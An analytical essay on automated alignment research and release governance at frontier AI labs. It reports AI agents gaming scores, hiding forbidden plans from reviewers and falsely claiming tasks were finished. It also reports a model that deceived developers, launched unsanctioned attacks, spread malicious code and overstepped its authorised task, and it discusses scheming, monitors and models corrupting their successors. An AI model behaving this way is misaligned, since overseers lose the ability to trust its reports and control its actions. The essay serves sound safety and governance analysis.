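People alone may not finish the research needed to find other ways to oversee AI before its written reasoning becomes unreliable. The argument's third premise is that intermediate AI systems could do much of this research. The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) describes using AI this way as AI companies' main alignment strategy.

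### How one model would help to align the next

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a typical version of the plan, which they think could go badly wrong. It runs in a cycle:

1. People choose research tasks and decide how to measure success.
2. Many copies of the current model, Agent N, work on the tasks alongside human researchers.
3. People check the results.
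4. The team uses the results to train Agent N+1, then combines all its evidence into an estimate of the probability that the new model is *scheming*, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective.
5. If the risk looks low enough, the developer puts Agent N+1 to work, and its tasks include aligning Agent N+2.

People hand over more of the research to each new agent. The first agent must not be scheming, because a scheming agent could sabotage everything that follows. Each new agent must also be close enough to the last that Agent N can do the research Agent N+1 requires.

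The plan needs a period when AI is good enough to help and people can still tell whether its work is right. A sudden jump in ability could skip this period. In a gradual takeoff, its length depends on the pace of progress. If a leading company would take a year at today's pace to get from the first useful systems to the first ones whose work people can't check, doubling the pace would cut the period to six months. Better methods of checking would extend it by letting people supervise more capable systems.

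### Which research people can check

Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) divides the work by what it produces. Empirical research uses experiments to learn, for example, which training methods reduce deception. Conceptual research works out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular system better aligned, for instance by producing training data for it. Researchers usually design a measure and run the experiment together, but Cotton-Barratt groups designing measures with conceptual work because AI may become good at running experiments before it can choose what they should measure.

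How easily people can verify the results varies as follows.

| Work | Example | How people can check it | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a score | Making a model resist jailbreaks | Test it on cases the research agent has never seen | The score may not reflect how the model behaves in real use |
| Engineering | Building a monitor for AI agents | Run it, read the code and try to get past it | Rare faults, or weaknesses that only a more capable attacker would find |
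| Conceptual work | Judging whether a test of honesty will still work on a much more capable model | Ask experts to argue it out | An assumption that all the experts share |

As frmsaul points out, people can give tasks with a clear score even to AI systems they don't trust, because anyone can verify the score. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) is fairly optimistic about empirical work in general, because much of it looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

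Yet an experiment that looks easy to check can involve many small judgements. Someone has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test and what an ambiguous result means. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

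### What AI agents have done so far

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on *weak-to-strong supervision*, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a future AI that surpasses them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. A method scores 0 if the strong model ends up no better than the weak one, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers. For example, if the weak model is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model would reach 80 percent after training on correct answers, a result of 75 percent scores 0.75.

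Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. This comparison favours the agents, because they could invent methods and submit unlimited attempts to the scoring server. Some of their gain may therefore come from picking whichever attempt happened to score best.

The results carried over unevenly to other problems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human baseline there. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. They tested only one idea in a simple way, so better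 results may be possible, but a success on small models may not transfer to large ones.

The agents also found ways to cheat:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher.
- On coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge.
- Some changed one prediction at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct answers.

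Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of these tricks, although they had worked hard to make the tests resistant to cheating. They caught and disqualified the entries that used them. Anthropic also acknowledges that it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation.

A second experiment, in August, covered ten familiar alignment failures, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent could train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The score combined three to five benchmarks and was zero if the attempt failed to improve on any one of them. The agents never saw the test questions.

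For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the researchers hid from the agents. The methods they selected for more testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, their gains did not generalise.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a person $150. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

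Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them either. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. The findings probably differ because the agents in that paper were creating benchmarks, whereas people had already chosen the benchmarks in the August experiment. This fits Cotton-Barratt's distinction, since human guidance mattered when someone still had to decide what to measure.

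The August agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, they hid a forbidden plan from the AI reviewer or built training data that imitated the benchmark. The true rate may be higher, because the figure counts only cheating that a monitor noticed and Claude Opus 4.8 then confirmed. *Aligning Autoresearch* also introduces HackBench, which tests whether research agents can find such cheating. It finds that they do not yet do this well enough, which is a serious weakness if AI is to check most of the work.

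Chen and colleagues' last experiment comes closest to the cycle that Bowkis and colleagues describe. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to produce training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's alignment score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training.

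There are reasons for caution about this result. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the score came from Petri, an automated auditing tool whose results Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. The models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than a month of progress at the rate METR measured for Anthropic. If a company released a new model every two or three months at that rate, each would be about five to seven points ahead of the last.

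### Using a supervisor AI

People could judge more difficult work with help from a second AI. In his 2022 discussion with Alfour, Christiano described a simplified scheme of this kind. A planning AI proposes actions, and people evaluate a random sample of them with help from a supervisor AI, which answers questions about what each action would do. Training rewards the planner for actions that people rate highly. If the evaluations are good enough that the planner can expect a low rating for any action it knows people would dislike on reflection, training should produce a planner that tries to propose good actions.

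Christiano imagined the planner and the supervisor as parts of the same model, trained on the same data. If the planner has learned that a software update would switch off an alarm, for example, the supervisor should be able to use that knowledge to warn people.

The scheme can fail in two ways. People may rate a bad plan highly because the supervisor misses the problem or does not explain it, in which case a better supervisor would help. The planner may also be deceptively aligned and behave well only during training. More accurate ratings do not solve this, because the planner's behaviour during training deserves high ratings.

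Alfour asked how the supervisor could judge plans more complex and dangerous than any it had seen in training. Christiano asked in return why the planner would learn to make such plans if the supervisor, with the same data and internal workings, could not learn to evaluate them. This is a good reason to expect the supervisor to improve along with the planner. But the supervisor still may not use everything the planner knows, and Christiano said his own research focused on cases where it does not.

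A supervisor can also break a difficult question into easier ones, but someone has to combine the answers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a model is not scheming. Suppose each would wrongly clear a scheming model 30 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would be wrong only about six times in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong in a way that invalidates them all, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least one in ten. Existing schemes have no good way to handle such shared errors.

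By November 2026, Christiano expected that fixes for cheating and better automated graders would help for the next few generations of models. According to Patel's summary of their interview, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AI systems will find a solution during the intelligence explosion.

The overall chance of success can be above one half even if each approach will probably fail. Three independent approaches with a 40 percent chance each would give a 78 percent chance that at least one works. But the approaches may share assumptions, and people would have to recognise which one had worked before relying on it. Much therefore depends on research that AI systems have not yet done and that people do not yet know how to judge.

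Experts disagree sharply about how hard this is. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August debate in which Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, who wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* with Bowkis and Buhl, indicated that he strongly disagreed. Evidently, someone can take the problems with automated research seriously without thinking the project is hopeless.

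### Can people delegate work they cannot judge?

A common objection is that people who cannot tell good alignment research from bad cannot safely delegate it to AI. This is a danger even if the AI isn't scheming, because if training rewards research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people miss. Bowkis and colleagues note that models already misreport their work on difficult tasks. In tests on impossible coding problems, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and in 29 percent of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished.

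The April experiment provides some evidence that judging alignment research is easier than producing it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to devise them. They expect understanding and checking such work to become harder if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow.

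People can also measure how well they judge AI research by testing themselves on questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks that an expert can evaluate but a layperson cannot. Researchers could give laypeople different kinds of AI help and see which brings their judgements closest to the expert's. One team could also use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team tries to find them. These tests would show where delegation is safe at today's level of difficulty, but not whether people could judge a superhuman researcher's work.

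In most sciences, experience eventually exposes a wrong judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the ether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. In alignment, experience might correct a mistake only after a developer has deployed a dangerous model. The objection is therefore much stronger for the final judgement that a model is safe than for the thousands of smaller experiments behind it.

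### Flaws that pass from one generation to the next

An undetected error can also affect every later round. If Agent N designs a faulty test for deception, later agents may spend months training models to pass it. If people wrongly conclude that Agent N+1 is safe, that model then helps to judge Agent N+2.

Suppose each handover has a 95 percent chance of being sound and no one ever corrects a mistake. The chance that every handover is sound is 86 percent after three generations but only 60 percent after ten. A gradual takeoff with many small steps therefore gives flaws more chances to enter. The small steps help only if they make each handover much safer or give people time to find earlier mistakes.

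A more capable model might well find problems in old research by re-examining it, and developers could ask models from other companies to review it. But models with similar training may have the same blind spots, and people may have to rely on a reviewer that took part in the misconduct, as the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in showed. Developers would need to keep older models and complete records so they could return to the last generation they had good reason to trust.

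The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer raises a more basic objection in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026). He argues that fully automating alignment research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the automated researcher would be the last alignment work that people did, and everything would then depend on how well they had done it. He calls relying on this a "Hail Mary" approach, though he considers it better than nothing if developers are going to start the process anyway.

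Keeping a person in charge of approvals may make little difference. Conitzer compares that person to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled someone high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on familiar questions, people would find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI's opinion of an even more capable AI.

The best reply is that full automation would spare people from having to align a superintelligence themselves. Their last decision would instead concern an AI only somewhat better at research than they are, which they could test far more thoroughly. This advantage depends on handing over the research late enough for the AI to be competent and early enough for people to understand it. Conitzer supports getting some help from capable AI, so his objection does not apply to the earlier rounds, in which people still choose the tasks and check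 the work.

### When capability research speeds up too

AI help makes a gradual takeoff safer only if safety research keeps up with the systems it is meant to control. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) considers this the key comparison. Capability researchers can usually try an idea, measure the result and try again. Some alignment questions can't be tested this way, because the direct test would give a possibly dangerous system the chance to do harm.

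A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that capability research also has objective external measures, such as revenue, whereas alignment ultimately depends on fallible human judgement. Even good tests may be slow. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each required only about half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days.

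The difficulty of evaluating AI work should hold back capability research to some extent, as well as safety research. Carlsmith points out that companies will put a lot of effort into evaluating work that is hard to check, because they need this to automate many valuable jobs. Their solutions might also help safety researchers. But the solutions may come too late in an intelligence explosion, and a method good enough for a commercial product may not be good enough when a mistake could be irreversible.

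If AI makes all research ten times as fast, a company could do as much research in an 18-month takeoff as its whole staff would do in 15 years without AI, so the balance matters a great deal. The tenfold increase is an assumption, well above METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall progress has roughly doubled.

| Research done in 18 months | Safety gets 5% | Safety gets 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 171 | 126 |
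| Safety research without AI help | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| Safety research if people can check all of it | 9 | 54 |
| Safety research if people discard the half they cannot check | 4.5 | 27 |
| Safety research if every result needs both halves | 1.6 | 9.8 |

With a 5 percent share, safety research grows tenfold, but the company still does 19 units of capability research for every unit of safety research. A 30 percent share reduces that to 2.3 units. It also slows capability research, which would take a little over 24 months to reach 171 units. By then the company would have done 73 units of safety research, about eight times as much as with the smaller share. Both shares are within the range that Christiano forecast for investment in alignment.

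The last row assumes that safety researchers cannot discard work they are unable to check. For example, an experiment may be useless until someone decides whether its result applies to the next model. If half of the work is uncheckable and people have to do it at the old pace, a result that once took a month now takes 0.55 months, with 0.05 for the checkable half and 0.5 for the rest. The speed-up is only about 1.8 times. A 30 percent share then achieves little more than a 5 percent share would if people could check everything.

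Accepting the unchecked half would look more productive than discarding it, but could be worse if its errors made a dangerous model appear safe. The table also leaves out growth in computing power, which would improve AI even without new ideas. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, it would grow eightfold during the takeoff.

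If people could check three-quarters of the work instead of half, the speed-up in the last row would rise from 1.8 to about 3.1. The company would get nearly 70 percent more safety research from the same staff, the same gain as raising safety's share from 5 to about 8.5 percent. This suggests that extra people and money should go first to designing better measures and testing whether reviewers catch errors, since agents can already run experiments with a clear score for a few dollars an hour.

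## Choosing what to do when a new model is ready

Better measures make a gradual takeoff safer only if someone acts on the results. Developers have several chances to act on each new model, from before training to after release. Evidence about the model improves with each stage, but changing course becomes harder because more people have the model and more money depends on going ahead.

### Before a large training run

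Senior researchers and executives at the company decide whether to start training. They can't observe the new model yet, but they know how its predecessor behaved, what the training will reward and how well the computers are cut off from the internet. This is the easiest time to remove a reward that encourages cheating, and the best time to set safety limits, because nobody has an impressive model to sell yet.

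In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any leading-edge reinforcement learning run. The ideal is a *safety case*, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases, but OpenAI admits that it can't yet make one as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

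Several executives would review each document, and any of them could veto the run. The reviewers would include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). Those in charge of the run would answer for its safety in their performance reviews. Developers would also record where they had used a model to produce training data or grade other models, so that if it proved misaligned, they could more easily trace the flaws it had passed to later generations and undo the effects.

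The main drawback is delay. The vetoes may also achieve little if the executives all fear falling behind a rival and all rely on a document written by the team that wants the run.

### After the first tests

Staff can now compare early versions of the model with thresholds the company set in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two. A model with *High* capability in a dangerous field needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with *Critical* capability also needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

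OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the exact test for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

- Without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks that use them.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

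OpenAI took until 1 September to conclude that Astra had crossed the threshold. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but the answers might have been in its training data. Staff therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Because OpenAI acted when it could no longer rule out the danger, it tightened security more than three weeks before it was sure.

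A threshold works less well if the company waits for its best estimate to cross it. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97.

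Suppose the central estimate is 1.97, with a standard error of 0.3. The chance that the true figure exceeds two is then about 46 percent, yet a company that acts only when the central estimate exceeds two would do nothing. If the company instead acted as soon as this chance reached 10 percent, it would act at an estimate of about 1.6. The earlier trigger would cause more false alarms, but these would do little harm if the first response is only more testing and tighter security.

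The evidence behind a threshold can be weak too. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. The report drew on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

### When staff start using the model

The developer alone usually decides when internal use of a new model begins, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Once it does begin, staff can see how the model behaves on long, real tasks, and safety researchers can use it in their work. The developer can also limit access to certain people or projects, but then some of its researchers can't use its best tool.

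This decision becomes more important as AI does more of the research, because a fault in an internal model can pass to its successors before any customer uses the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that a misaligned model could try to corrupt its successor or set up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company. Tests run on the final version shortly before release come too late to prevent this.

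Faster research also widens the gap between the models staff use and those the public can see. At the rate METR measured, Anthropic's best models gain about seven points on its capability index in three months, compared with fewer than four at the earlier rate. If a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it, the gap between its internal and public models nearly doubles. A longer delay widens the gap further unless the company also restricts internal use.

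In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, though some thought training should stop. Anthropic responded, correctly, that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that kept its models private while using them to build better ones would also lose the warnings that outside users provide.

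OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use begins. Research training takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. That helps only if somebody recognises the danger in time, and OpenAI's staff did not do so before the Hugging Face break-in.

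By this stage, the developer also needs to have secured the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's monitoring, and the developer can't take them back. OpenAI encrypts saved versions of Astra and isolates the systems that hold them. Limiting access reduces the risk of theft but slows research and makes outside scrutiny harder. Evaluators can be targets too. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software might also be able to defeat the security around its own weights.

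### When customers get access

Company leaders decide on a model's release, although governments can now influence them. Release exposes the model to far more varied tasks than any test does. It also lets security experts use the model to repair software before attackers get similar tools, and a staged release gives those experts a head start. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received Astra first and that paying subscribers and developers would follow within days. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

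OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work by people defending computer systems. In tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore also watches for suspicious accounts and applies stricter limits to them.

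A staged release can fail because its stages are too short or because the tests before it were too narrow. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of trials, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

On 28 September, 25 days after the launch, AISI reported that Astra had made unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) recounts that the model created fake identities to deceive developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real. OpenAI's test resembled the company's last accident, whereas AISI's tempted the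 model in a different way. A few days of limited access would probably not have revealed the difference.

### After an incident

On-call staff make the first decisions after an incident, and executives then decide whom to tell. They have records of what the model did in the world, which no earlier test could provide. They can withdraw the model, search for similar cases and trace what it has contributed to other models. Disclosure may bring lawsuits and lost customers, so companies have reason to delay it. Jackson criticises OpenAI because its agents accessed Australian government medical data and the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks.

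A delay also prevents other developers from learning of the danger. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is sensible for a flaw that attackers could exploit. Other developers could still receive a confidential warning at once, because they need to know what kind of behaviour to look for, not how to reproduce an attack.

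Voluntary reporting is most likely to fail when the news is worst. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company's safety practices align with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Even where a law requires disclosure, a regulator relies on the company to notice an incident and describe it accurately, unless someone outside the company can see the records.

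### Outside evaluators with inside access

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This began in September, when Amodei committed to giving evaluators access similar to an employee's. Altman soon made the same commitment. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies also promised to work with independent auditors, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

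Six METR researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. Under the terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, and METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the organization's access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project on whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.

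| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Agreed parts of training, evaluation and internal use | A few models, their written reasoning and selected evaluations |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and every result about internal-only models |

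Transluce can study at least one internal-only model but can't publish what it finds there. OpenAI's board committee will receive the full findings. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

METR and Goodfire are also working with OpenAI. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme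 much more restrictive than Altman had suggested.

Inside access has already led to the correction of a public claim, because METR could compare the two versions of Anthropic's August report. But it did not let the public check METR's own conclusions. For the study of research acceleration, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October. According to METR, Anthropic said its redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers. This concern is legitimate, but some useful evidence will probably stay hidden because the new redaction categories include model architecture.

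Anthropic compares the arrangement to examiners who work inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and because METR is understaffed and has close social ties to people at AI companies. The ban on vetoes, which Anthropic announced a month later, answers part of this criticism. METR has also secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should help with staffing. But METR can still only publish, without the government backing that bank examiners have.

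An evaluator who can't stop a run can still affect it if the company agrees beforehand which findings would trigger a pause. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or refute. A claim such as "our monitors cover all internal use" is definite enough for an outsider to disprove. The company would also have to decide in advance what it will do if the claim is false.

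### What the US government can examine and stop

The United States government can stop a release, although it calls its system voluntary. A June 2026 executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement but called for a framework under which developers would give the government access to their leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

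Thirty days could be enough to find some serious problems. AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra within 25 days of launch, so a capable government team with earlier access might have reached similar results before launch. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to strengthen public institutions that can do such testing. But shortly before release, a model has already been through months of training and possibly internal use, so many of the dangers may already have arisen.

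The framework also lacks transparency. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that officials would not disclose how it worked. Outsiders can't tell whether the government applies the same standard to every company. A developer that doesn't know what will trigger a ban may also hesitate to report problems voluntarily. Publishing the criteria would reduce both problems, even if the test questions stayed secret.

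### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest case so far of a company giving up a release because of alignment tests. Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model was worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised task and at reporting what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

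The two faults are worse together, because people can stop a model that goes beyond its instructions if it reports this honestly. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) describes plans to launch the cancelled model in October for more complex work with less human help, so users would have had fewer chances to notice either fault.

The delay left OpenAI without its best new product just before DevDay, its annual event for developers, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. OpenAI was already under commercial pressure not to pause. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies might end up on different release schedules while both prepared to sell shares. But OpenAI still had plenty to sell. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed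 apps* (2026) points out that it had released three other models that month.

OpenAI said it would keep the same base model and work on the failures in later versions. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026), at most two months after the planned October launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Early results for the replacement are encouraging. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures how often AI agents cheat, found that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of any model tested. But cheating only partly overlaps with the faults in GPT-6.1, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

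The episode shows that an alignment result can change a major commercial decision during a gradual takeoff when the delay is a matter of weeks. It does not show that OpenAI would accept a delay of a year, or that a company with no other new models would make the same decision. Cancelling a launch also does not stop internal use. Comparing a model with its predecessor is a weak standard if the predecessor has serious faults, as AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest. Jackson thinks OpenAI probably decided correctly but objects to leaving such decisions to a private company. The case supports both points, because the only people who could see the full results also had the most to lose from acting on them.

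### A failed test eight weeks before launch

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in eight weeks. The model passes every alignment test except one, which checks whether it reports its own actions honestly. It gives a false report in 6 percent of tasks, above the 2 percent limit set before training.

The team should first check whether the result could be due to chance. If the test had 50 tasks, 6 percent is three false reports, and a model exactly at the limit would produce at least that many about 8 percent of the time. If it had 500 tasks, 6 percent is 30 false reports, and a model at the limit would almost never produce that many. Running more tasks may take only a day or two.

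| Option | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on time with extra monitoring | Avoids delay and may catch most false reports | Leaves the fault in the model and depends on the monitor |
| Launch without long, unsupervised tasks | Keeps people close enough to notice many errors | Gives up much of the product's value, and users may find ways around the limit |
| Retrain the last stage and test again | May remove the fault within eight weeks | May teach the model to pass the test without becoming honest |
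| Postpone the launch without a new date | Gives researchers time to find the cause | Costs sales, and does little for safety if internal use continues |
| Abandon this version and return to the base model | Removes faults that came from later training | Takes longest and won't help if the fault began in the base model |

A monitor that caught 90 percent of false reports would leave 0.6 percent of tasks affected, well below the limit. But if customers ran a million tasks a day, it would still miss 6,000 false reports daily. That might be tolerable when users can easily correct the mistakes, but much less so when the agent changes security settings or trains other models.

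Retraining is the best first choice if the team understands the fault, but with repeated attempts, a dishonest model can pass the test by chance. Suppose the test wrongly passes a dishonest model one time in ten. If the team makes five new versions and none is more honest, there is about a 41 percent chance that at least one will pass. The company should therefore keep a second test hidden from the people doing the retraining and have an outside evaluator run it.

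The company could reasonably spend the first two weeks confirming the failure and looking for its cause, the next four retraining, and the last two on the hidden test. It should decide at the start to delay the launch if the model fails again or the results are late. If the fault appears only in long tasks, it could release a version that doesn't perform them. It should not raise the 2 percent limit in the seventh week, when the pressure to launch is greatest.

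The company shouldn't wait until the end of this plan to restrict internal use. On the first day, it should stop the model from working on its successors, check what the model has already contributed to them, and limit it to closely monitored tasks.

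## Deciding when to slow development down

Delaying one model does little to slow AI progress if its developer keeps doing research with other models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that postponing a large training run by six weeks while research continues would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. To slow a takeoff, people have to limit the research itself, either by stopping work on more capable systems (a *pause*) or by continuing it below full speed (*pacing*).

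A slowdown or pause is worthwhile only if people can use the extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He believes researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk.

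### How safety knowledge could catch up

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a takeoff that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months. The developer's compute doubles every six months. Half of it goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers.

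Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F)√(xK),

where K is total compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive that research is with the help of current AI. Research becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff, so progress accelerates sharply. The first half of the climb takes 15 months and the second half takes three.

Safety knowledge, S, grows at the rate

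dS/dt = σ[0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05)],

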